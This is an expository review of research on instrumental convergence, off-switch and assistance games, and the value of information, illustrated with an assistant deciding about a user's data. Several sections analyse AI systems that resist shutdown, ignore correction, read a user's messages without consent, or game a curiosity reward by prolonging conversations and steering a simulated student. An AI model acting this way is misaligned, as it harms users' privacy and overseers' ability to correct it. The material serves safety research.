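- **Almost surely non-uniform.** With probability 1, the agent does not value all outcomes equally. An agent that did would in effect have no goals.

Suppose an agent with a randomly generated utility function must choose between two positions. A sub-goal is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position that ranks higher by that sub-goal as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

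Proposition 1 covers the simplest case of one set of lotteries being larger than another, in which the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and at least one more lottery. Suppose the company offers the assistant permission to send the user reminders, and the assistant can accept without losing any of its existing options. Tarsney proves that seeking power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

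The agent can't do worse with the larger set, because its favourite lottery from the smaller set is still available. Tarsney uses geometry to show that it sometimes does better. The lotteries in the smaller set form a solid shape without dents, so a flat surface can separate that shape from any lottery outside it. The direction across that surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the outside lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions also rank it first, and by regularity this group has a positive probability. However, an agent with no use for reminders is indifferent to the permission and may decline it.

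Proposition 2 requires the smaller set to lie entirely in the interior of the larger one. Seeking power in this sense is absolutely convergent. The larger set extends in every direction around the agent's favourite lottery from the smaller set, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This makes it strictly better off, whatever its goal. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this case because they can help with any goal, although he admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

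Proposition 2 also implies that an agent that is strictly better off in the more powerful position will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get there. Under Proposition 1, only some agents would accept that risk.

Few real choices fit either proposition, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. Proposition 3 therefore compares the sizes of the two sets, regardless of which outcomes they contain. One set counts as at least as large as another if relabelling the outcomes can make it contain the other. Power in this sense is weakly convergent because, by symmetry, relabelling a set doesn't change how likely a random agent is to prefer it, and adding lotteries to a set can't make it less attractive.

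Power in this sense is not strictly convergent, however, and Tarsney's counterexample needs only three outcomes:

| Choice | Available probabilities of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Up | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Down | either 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Going up offers one lottery, and going down offers two. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't change the odds. By a fourth proposition, strict convergence holds again when the relabelled set fits inside the interior of the other set.

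### Where power stops predicting behaviour

Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Imagine four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6. The better position depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes:

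| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Some distributions that meet Tarsney's three conditions consist almost entirely of the first type of agent, and others almost entirely of the second. The observer can't predict the agent's choice without knowing more about where its goals came from.

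The same problem could easily arise with data. An assistant might have to choose between a full history of one user and a short profile of each of a thousand users. Neither option includes the other, so Propositions 1 and 2 do not apply. Which is more useful depends on the assistant's objective.

An agent's behavior becomes predictable again if it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's utility function. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Most agents would therefore have reason to pursue it unless doing so required large sacrifices or they were already doing very well. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting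 behavior in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

An assistant that can only take notes and send reminders is far from having absolute power. The argument applies to it most strongly when it gives up almost nothing to gain the extra data or option, because the case is then close to Proposition 1.

### Worth having but not worth pursuing

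Gallow warns that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that power or resources would be useful to an agent if it had them to the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars might help Gallow pursue his own ends, he writes, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve its own mind first.

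One reply is that a very capable system could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires. This seems right for goals in general, but unless the system has some aversion to storing data, the objection has less force for data retention than for billionaires, because software can often store another fact with very little effort.

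Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then every agent benefits from having more power. In the same sense, every agent would benefit from being able to dance the Macarena if it gave up nothing for that ability, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent robots will dance the Macarena.

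Tarsney replies that his definitions do not refer to the agent's own ends, and that his first two propositions, though elementary, have consequences for the risks an agent will take. Turner and colleagues answer more directly with an example where the route to more power is usually not optimal. If the claim were true by definition, it could not have exceptions like this one.

In his main case, which doesn't depend on either of these objections, Gallow tests the thesis by calculating what a rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. He assumes that an observer expects the agent to like every possible world equally well, that the agent is as likely to like a world more than expected as less, and that learning how much it likes one world reveals nothing about the others. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever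 the acts are. With three or more acts, and desires that follow bell curves, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias could even count against an agent improving its own mind, which is on Bostrom's list, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards and so may leave more to chance. For decisions made in several stages, Gallow finds biases towards preserving desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but he denies that the second is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals.

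Gallow's result for single decisions is compatible with Tarsney's propositions, because an agent that makes only one choice gets no benefit from having options later. A deeper difference is that Gallow thinks an outcome's description should include how the agent got there. "The user slept well after the assistant read her diary" and "the user slept well and nobody read her diary" are then different outcomes, and an agent may care about the difference. If so, reading the diary no longer gives the agent everything it had before and more, and Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

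Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions in this way. He concedes that no action could then be absolutely convergent, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to it. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities could cancel out and leave the weaker forms of convergence intact. Developers differ from this observer because they can try to train an agent to be averse to reading diaries.

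### Promoting a goal compared with what?

Sharadin objects to the second premise, that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline. Sharadin shows that this baseline is hard to specify. Suppose it is the probability of success if the agent does nothing, and imagine a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it doesn't count as promoting it on this account, because it leaves the probability of success equal to the baseline.

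Sharadin's preferred solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. The second premise is then incomplete, because it leaves out the comparison. Acquiring resources may promote almost any goal compared with doing nothing, but often not compared with getting on with the task. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor its main rival, which is based on fit instead of probability, supports Bostrom's conclusion. Even if there are reasons to pursue such sub-goals, Sharadin expects those reasons to be very weak.

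This is a good objection to the informal argument, but it weakens the theorems less because they already compare options. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing one action with another, and Tarsney's propositions are about choices between two positions. Sharadin's point still limits what anyone can conclude from the theorems. An assistant may have a reason to keep a sleep diary rather than delete it, but no reason to compile one rather than answer the user's question.

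### From ideal agents to trained systems

According to Tarsney's summary, David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning don't show what they are supposed to show, and don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems are limited, because they assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and make substantial assumptions about its situation, such as the separate regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. His own framework avoids both limits, but it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption.

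Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies, and they acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise describe their agent as more or less omniscient. These assumptions matter in practice because an agent can't use an option it doesn't know about. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person who buys a ticket without knowing the winning number has the power to win.

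Turner and colleagues suggest a modified definition of power that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible one. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but reaching each of two of them requires choosing one particular action from an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random averages 1/2. Once it has found the three easy states, it averages 3/4, and if it knew how to reach all five, it would average 5/6. The branch with the hidden states gives more power under the original definition, but the other branch gives more power to an agent that can't find them.

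This makes the theory more realistic, but it still describes an agent that chooses actions for their results, which some trained systems may not do. The models that learned to choose answer A, for instance, had probably learned a shortcut rule rather than a goal. If an assistant has only learned to end every chat with a question, the theorems give no reason to expect it to look for other ways of getting information.

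A remaining problem is that results about random goals may not apply to trained systems. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that, although an arbitrary reward function tends to favour power-seeking, designers don't pick reward functions arbitrarily. Designers try to specify good ones, though it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

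Tarsney replies that convergence is only one premise of the case for concern. If agents tend to seek power by default, developers need to be confident before release that training has removed the tendency, which could be difficult. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is difficult, or that the goals of real systems are anything like random. In an online discussion of his own paper, Gallow asks critics of his distribution to say which one they would use instead.

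For a system with a vague directive, a more realistic distribution of goals would probably concentrate on readings of the directive and on the proxies used in training. The assistant might aim to improve the user's mood, improve her long-run health, raise her ratings or increase her return visits. These goals are far more alike than making paperclips and calculating digits of pi, because all four depend on one person. Facts about her would help with every one of them, and continued contact with her would too, at least for a while. The case for data collection and user retention as sub-goals could therefore be stronger for such an assistant than for an agent with random goals, while the case for acquiring energy or raw materials is weaker. No theorem establishes this, and the argument would fail if training had also given the assistant a firm aversion to collecting personal data.

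## What changes when the system is unsure of its own objective

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want has a reason to keep its options open. In 1979 the economist David Kreps formalized this idea as "preference for flexibility". He considered people who choose a menu now and a dish from it later, and who never prefer a menu to a longer one that includes the same dishes. If their preferences also meet one consistency condition, they choose between menus as if they were unsure which of several tastes they will have later. They value a menu by its best dish under each taste, averaged over the tastes.

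The assistant is in a similar position. If it could learn which reading of its directive is correct before acting, it would get 10 instead of the 6 it gets from the compromise. The difference of 4 is an option value, the value of keeping choices open until it knows more. Unlike the agents in the theorems about random goals, the assistant doesn't know its own objective.

### Waiting for clarification

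Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that will learn its true objective only later. They compare it to the staff of an empty restaurant, who prepare for a range of orders because they don't know what the next customer will want. Until the agent learns its objective, it has only a probability for each possible reward function, and it can't do anything to learn the objective sooner.

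The agent's expected value provably has two parts: the average reward it collects before it learns its objective, and its POWER in the state it has reached by then. POWER is how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over the possible reward functions. So POWER is now part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of learning its objective at every step. Its best policy until then is the one that maximises an ordinary, fully known reward:

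R′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) × (average reward in *s*) + *p* × (average of the best totals from *s*)

If the answer has a fixed chance *p* of arriving at each step, the discount rate falls from γ to (1 − *p*)γ. A designer who knows only that the answer takes *n* steps on average should set *p* to 1/*n*, because a fixed chance per step adds the fewest assumptions.

To apply this to the assistant, let each step be one evening and let γ be 0.9, so that 10 every evening forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The assistant can enrol the user in a programme of half an hour's company every evening, which nobody can cancel once it has started. This is the compromise made irreversible, and it is worth 6 an evening, or 60 in total. Alternatively, the assistant can wait. Waiting pays nothing until someone explains which reading they meant, and 10 an evening after that. Its value *W* satisfies

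*W* = 0.9 × [*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × *W*],

because by the next evening the assistant either has the answer or is back where it started. Solving for *W* gives 90*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*).

At *p* = 0.1 waiting is worth 47.4, so the assistant should start the programme. At *p* = 0.2 waiting is worth 64.3, so it should wait. The better choice changes at *p* = 1/6, where the expected wait for an answer is six evenings. The theorem gives the same switching point, since R′ is 90*p* for waiting and 6 + 54*p* for the programme.

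| Choice | Average reward | POWER | Value at *p* = 0.1 | Value at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 47.4 | 64.3 |
| Irreversible programme | 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Compromise it can drop at any time | 6 | 10 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

The option in the last row does better than the other two whenever there is any chance of an answer. Uncertainty about the objective is therefore a reason to avoid actions that nobody can undo, but not a reason to do nothing. Deleting a user's history can't be undone, and losing the user often can't be either, so an assistant that expects clarification has some reason to keep both, even if neither helps now. The same reasoning counts against passing the user's data to a third party, because the assistant can't take it back.

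Turner and colleagues tested the value of keeping options open in two small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised a stated reward with one that was also penalised for changing how well it could pursue a set of random goals. They scored each agent as if it learned its true reward after ten steps. In the first grid, an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to the goal, and the penalised agent did better for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In the second, where an agent could bump into a passer-by, the penalised agent did better for only 493, and they were unsure why the results differed. Perhaps bumping into someone closes off fewer options than wedging a crate in a corner.

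Their theorem can also be written as a penalty on lost future ability, with a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) takes this weight to grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, and suggests that an agent becomes more cautious if it expects correction later. This looks like a slip, because the weight actually falls to zero, and in the assistant example the agent with the lower *p* takes the irreversible option.

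A more serious limit is the assumption that the agent will learn its objective whatever it does. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking POWER in an environment it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it, or go where they can't easily reach it.

### When no clarification is coming

If *p* is zero, waiting has no value and R′ is the average reward. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it knew that function to be the average of the possible ones, a general principle that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes as well known.

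An assistant with a vague directive and no prospect of clarification therefore acts like one with the precise goal of maximising the average of the two readings. It has no reason to ask what anyone meant, even though its compromise may look cautious, and the arguments about sub-goals of precise objectives fully apply to it.

The average also depends on the scale used to score each reading. If the developers score "better over the years" out of 100 instead of 10, committing to that reading averages 50 an evening, and the compromise averages (6 + 60)/2 = 33. The assistant now sends the user to bed early every night, although neither reading has changed.

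A vague directive doesn't guarantee that the system is uncertain in this sense. The system may have learned one reading during training, much as the coin agent learned to go right. It may then give the other reading no probability, in which case none of these results apply to it.

### Asking and deferring

The same uncertainty can also give a system a reason to ask people what they want and to accept correction. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a human and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three principles behind the approach:

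- The system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as well as possible.
- At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a very small game of this kind. The system has one possible action, whose value to the human is *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the system off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the off switch.

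Suppose the assistant is considering muting the user's phone at eleven. Muting is worth 4 if it suits her and −6 if it doesn't, and the assistant is 70% sure it suits her. Muting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If she always judges correctly, asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she approves muting when it suits her and blocks it when it doesn't.

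| The assistant's confidence | Act without asking | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.88 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.98 |

Their first theorem generalises the third column. If the human is perfectly rational, asking her is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the action could either help or harm. This holds even for a very confident system. The result depends on her answer carrying information about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, asking could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

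In the last column, the assistant asks when it is 70% sure but not when it is 95% sure, because by then her mistakes would do more harm than her corrections would prevent. Not asking can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Their second theorem gives an exact condition for a system whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². It prefers to ask if and only if

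(|μ| / σ²) × Pr(*C*) < E[π̇].

Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules what the system would have done by itself. E[π̇] measures how sharply her approval rises, on average, as the action gets better for her. So the system asks the human when it is unsure (large σ²), it has no strong leaning (small |μ|), and her decisions track her interests. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with a human of limited rationality, a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

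Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system is most useful to the human when its uncertainty about its objective matches the evidence it has. If developers make it more uncertain than that, it defers to the human more often but achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### Where the argument for deference breaks down

In the off-switch game the human knows everything relevant that the system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of her operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

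| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has, so her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Although both want the same thing and she makes no mistakes, under the best joint plan the AI sometimes acts without asking her.

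Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything its user knows loses nothing by never asking. An assistant that collects enough data about one person moves towards that case. In some games, however, the AI defers less when it has less information or the human has more.

Asking must also have no downside, as Freedman and Gleave showed in work that Garber and colleagues cite. When the assistant is 95% confident, asking even a user who is always right gains it only 3.8 − 3.5 = 0.3. If the question annoys her by more than that, the assistant does better to mute the phone without asking.

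A system can also fail to understand a correction in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The next block has to go at the side for the shape the person wants, but could go at the side or on top for the only other shape the robot considers. The robot assumes that the person works as if alone, choosing at random between equally good moves.

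If the robot initially assigns probability *b* to the right shape, the person raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*) by placing a block at the side. A starting value of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to the wrong shape and completes it. Placing the block on top doesn't help either, because the robot then adds the side block and builds the same wrong shape. The person can't prevent this if *b* starts below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person is.

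A robot would do better if it assumed that people choose their moves partly to inform it. It would take the side block as a signal, since someone who wanted the other shape could have built upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for a certain class of games. Assistance games in general take too much computation to solve exactly while the system is running.

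All of this assumes that the programmers described the system's uncertainty correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows the harm a single error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his game, the human gains 1 from a safe action and either gains 2 or loses 50 from a risky one, with equal chances. Only the human knows which. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system is just as uncertain as the others, but it values the risky action more in both cases, so it ignores whatever the human recommends. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most they can gain in any game is 2.

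Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown, the human can get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and switching off any system that disobeys. If the faulty system can avoid the situations where the switch works, the expected result is negative again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, rather than on the whole system being free of errors.

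The best-known objection, the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without a programming error. The system defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it could often do better by learning that from observation and then acting alone. In the phone example, suppose the assistant is 70% confident and could find out for certain by reading a month of the user's messages. Its expected value from reading them before acting is 2.8, the same as from asking a user who is always right and 0.92 more than from asking one who is right 80% of the time. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game doesn't cover this case, because the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective.

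Designers can't easily fix this by making the system believe it will learn nothing from observing the user. It would then also expect to learn nothing about what she wants from her decision to switch it off, and would lose its reason to defer to her.

Defenders of the approach reply that if the system gave the user's true objective some probability from the start and learned correctly, it would be right about what she wanted by the time it stopped deferring to her. They see the main difficulty as choosing the initial set of possible objectives. Critics accept much of this but say it supports their point, because they wanted a system that accepts correction even when its designers chose that set badly. For example, if every objective the assistant considers leaves out the user's privacy, it can read all her messages and never learn that she minded.

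## Why gathering and storing data pays, and where AI systems do it

Reading a user's messages would help an assistant only if they led it to act differently. Decision theorists measure this gain with the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in 1966 with the example of a company deciding how much to bid for a contract.

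### What one answer is worth

On any given evening, the assistant with two readings of "help people live better" has these options:

| Act | "Better from day to day" is right | "Better over the years" is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her company | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Send her to bed | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best act in each column | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Knowing which reading is right would raise the assistant's result from 6 to 10, as before, so the value of that information is 4. The assistant should give up at most that much to get it.

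Learning what the directive means is worth less when the directive is clearer. If one reading is 90% likely, the assistant can act on it with an expected value of 9, so certainty would add only 1. If the directive allows only one reading, asking what it means is worth 0, though asking how to carry it out may still be useful.

Evidence about what people want is rarely conclusive. Suppose the odds are even at first, and the user's tone points to the right reading 80% of the time. The assistant would follow this hint and expect 8, which is 2 more than the compromise earns, so the hint is worth 2. A hint that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the assistant can expect only 6 from following it, the same as from the compromise.

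Two such weak hints can still be worth something together. If their errors are independent, they point to the same reading 52% of the time, and that reading is then right about 69% of the time. Acting on it is worth about 6.9, and when the hints disagree, the assistant falls back on the compromise. The average is 6.48, a gain of 0.48 from two facts that are each worthless alone. A system that reasons this way has a use for large numbers of trivial details, and an auditor who checked them one at a time might not see why.

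### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the theorem as follows: an informed decision has at least as high an expected utility as an uninformed one, and a higher one if the information might affect the decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

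The table above illustrates the idea of the proof. An uninformed agent picks one row for all columns and gets the largest of the row averages. An informed agent picks the largest entry in each column and gets the average of those. The informed agent's average can't be smaller, because it could always pick the uninformed agent's row in every column.

Tarsney uses the same reasoning to classify information as a convergent instrumental goal. Free information never shrinks an agent's set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learned and do whatever it would have done otherwise.

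Under the theorem, a fact that can't change any decision has no value. If a system is translating one letter, the name of the user's sister is useless unless the letter mentions her. If an assistant is told to help the user live better, it is hard to name a fact about the user's life that could never matter. Most such facts would have very little value, but the directive gives the assistant few grounds for ruling any of them out.

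### When information is not worth having

Tarsney admits that information is almost never free, but defends the theorem as a useful idealisation. As in the phone example, a question is worth asking only if the gain outweighs the annoyance. Learning which reading of the directive is right is worth 4 at even odds but only 1 if the assistant is already 90% sure, so a vaguer directive justifies a more intrusive question.

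Skyrms points out two further assumptions, one of which is that looking doesn't change what the agent is looking at. He illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Abbott keeps asking Costello whether a match is still dry, and Costello finally says he lit it to make sure. An assistant makes the same mistake if it wakes the user to ask whether she is asleep.

The other assumption is that the agent is sure it will learn correctly from the information and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates his beliefs perfectly but always picks the worst option. Stored data raises a more ordinary problem, because the company may later retrain the assistant to sell mattresses. A detailed record of the user's bad nights could then be used against her.

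Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion can fail even for a perfectly rational agent. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography has good reason not to find out who the villain is before choosing between them, because knowing would spoil the novel.

In a stranger case, an agent can look out of a window, where it would see only the weather. A reliable predictor has already put money in one of two boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box. Before it looks, the expected value of that choice is only $0.50, so it should not look.

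A user who expects an AI assistant to read everything may write less frankly, which makes her messages less informative, or stop using it. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the classical theory to cases like this, where gathering information can change how other parties behave.

The assistant can include such reactions in its calculation. Suppose reading her messages would reveal the right interpretation, but there is a probability *q* that she would notice and leave before the assistant could help, an outcome worth 0. Reading them is then worth 10 × (1 − *q*), which is better than the compromise only if *q* is below 40%. An assistant already 90% sure of the right interpretation would read them only if *q* were below 10%. These thresholds are based only on the assistant's success that evening, not on the user's privacy.

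### Collecting data before the objective is known

In these examples, the agent has a list of possible objectives and a probability for each. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has no such list. It works in two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The learner acts in an unfamiliar environment and records what happens, but gets no reward.
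2. **Planning.** Someone gives it a reward function, possibly the most awkward one they can think of. It must find a nearly optimal policy from its records, without collecting anything more.

The researchers measure cost by the number of episodes, or runs through the environment, in the first phase. Let *S* be the number of states the environment can be in, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode, and ε how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

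- about *SAH*² / ε² if the learner knows the reward function from the start;
- at least *S*²*AH*² / ε² if it has to be ready for any reward function.

So in the worst case, a learner that doesn't know what the data is for needs *S* times as much of it, which with 50 states means 50 times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the lower bound, although the number of episodes it needs grows faster with *H* than the bound does.

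The extra factor makes sense because a learner that isn't given the reward has to estimate the probability of every state that could follow each action, as any of them might turn out to matter. When the reward is given, the learner needs to estimate only the average value of what follows each action.

Their method deliberately collects data indiscriminately. For each state and step, the learner is rewarded only for reaching that state at that step, and it learns a policy for getting there. It then follows a random mixture of the resulting policies and records everything. It can ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach, such as one that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, because they hardly affect the result. An assistant that prepared for its directive this way would ask the user about her debts and diet as well as her sleep.

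A vague directive usually leaves fewer possibilities open than this. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a result for a learner that only has to prepare for *N* reward functions. The data it needs grows with *S* instead of *S*², and with the logarithm of *N*, so going from two possible readings to a thousand would multiply the data by about ten. The extra data needed when the reward is unknown also depends on the environment. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for environments with a certain linear structure.

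These theorems are about how much data a learner would need, and are not evidence that language models explore like this. They may describe developers better. Jin and colleagues note that developers often revise a reward function by trial and error, and would need fresh data each time if they collected only what the current version required. A single broad dataset works for every version. Collecting it is the developers' decision, but it is useful for the same reason: they don't yet know what they will want.

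### Why it pays to keep the data

A broad dataset is useful for later objectives only if someone keeps it. Suppose storing one evening's notes costs the assistant 0.01, and the notes could later settle which reading is right and so gain it 4. Keeping them pays if

(chance of use) × 4 > 0.01,

which means whenever the chance of use exceeds 1 in 400. If the assistant paid the 0.01 every night, the notes would have to prove useful about once every 400 nights, or roughly once in 13 months.

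Under a narrow directive, the chance of using stored data again often drops to zero. Once a system has translated and delivered a letter, it no longer needs the letter, so even a tiny storage cost is a reason to delete it. Under a vague directive, the small chances of many different uses add up. Suppose the notes have six possible uses, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000 and a gain of 4. Each use is worth 0.002, too little to cover the cost of storage, but all six together are worth 0.012.

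The calculation changes if it includes harm to the user. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the notes leak, and a leak would cost her 40, keeping them has an expected cost of 0.05 instead of 0.01. The notes would then be worth keeping only if the chance of using them exceeded 1 in 80. But a system makes this adjustment only if its objective includes her privacy. If it is maximising return visits, a leak matters only as far as it drives users away.

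The same reasoning can favour deletion. Once the assistant is certain which reading is right, notes that bear only on that question are useless to it, and it should stop using storage on them. This will rarely happen if its directive has no stopping point and other questions about the user keep coming up.

A company can make the same calculation for itself, but data retention is then the company's choice and not a sub-goal of the assistant.

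### Dialogue models trained to be curious

Developers can also reward a model directly for finding things out about its user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, did this with a language model that played a teacher. A second model played a student who preferred either hands-on activities or listening, for instance to stories. After each turn, a third model estimated from the conversation how likely each preference was. The researchers used that estimate to calculate an extra reward for the teacher.

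They tried several versions of the reward. One paid for the increase in the probability of the student's true preference on each turn, and another paid for the level of that probability. The baseline was a model trained only on the quality of the whole conversation. An AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared pairs of conversations:

| Reward for learning about the student | Preferred to baseline for personalisation | Preferred to baseline for quality |
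|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of the probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Level of probability | 63% | 40.5% |

The model rewarded for increases in probability learned to ask about the student's preference on the first turn. The baseline model mostly got this information only when the student happened to mention it.

Rewarding the level of the probability estimate, rather than its increase, also made conversations longer. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first question and stays there. A reward for the increase is 0.4 in total, however long the conversation lasts. A reward for the level, measured from the starting value of 0.5, adds 0.4 every turn, for a total of 1.2 after three turns and 4 after ten. The model therefore gained more reward by continuing to talk after it had learned what it needed. No one had asked for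 longer conversations, and Wan and colleagues report that they lowered the quality.

The reward for increases avoids this because of a general theorem. If a designer adds a reward that depends only on the change in some quantity, with the right adjustment for discounting, the best policy stays the same. In theory, such a reward can speed up learning without making information an end in itself.

Another version rewarded the teacher when the estimate became more certain, whether or not it was correct. This led to what the researchers call "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tried to make the student look like one particular type. In one conversation, the student said that she preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on work. Apparently, a system rewarded for confidence can earn that reward by making the user easier to classify. The researchers attribute the behavior partly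 to the main reward, which ignored the individual student's preferences.

The developers chose to have the model collect information in this experiment, so it isn't evidence that a model will discover on its own that facts about users are useful. It does show that the exact form of the reward matters a lot. The students were also simulated and had only two possible preferences, so learning what they wanted was far simpler than learning how a real person would like to live.

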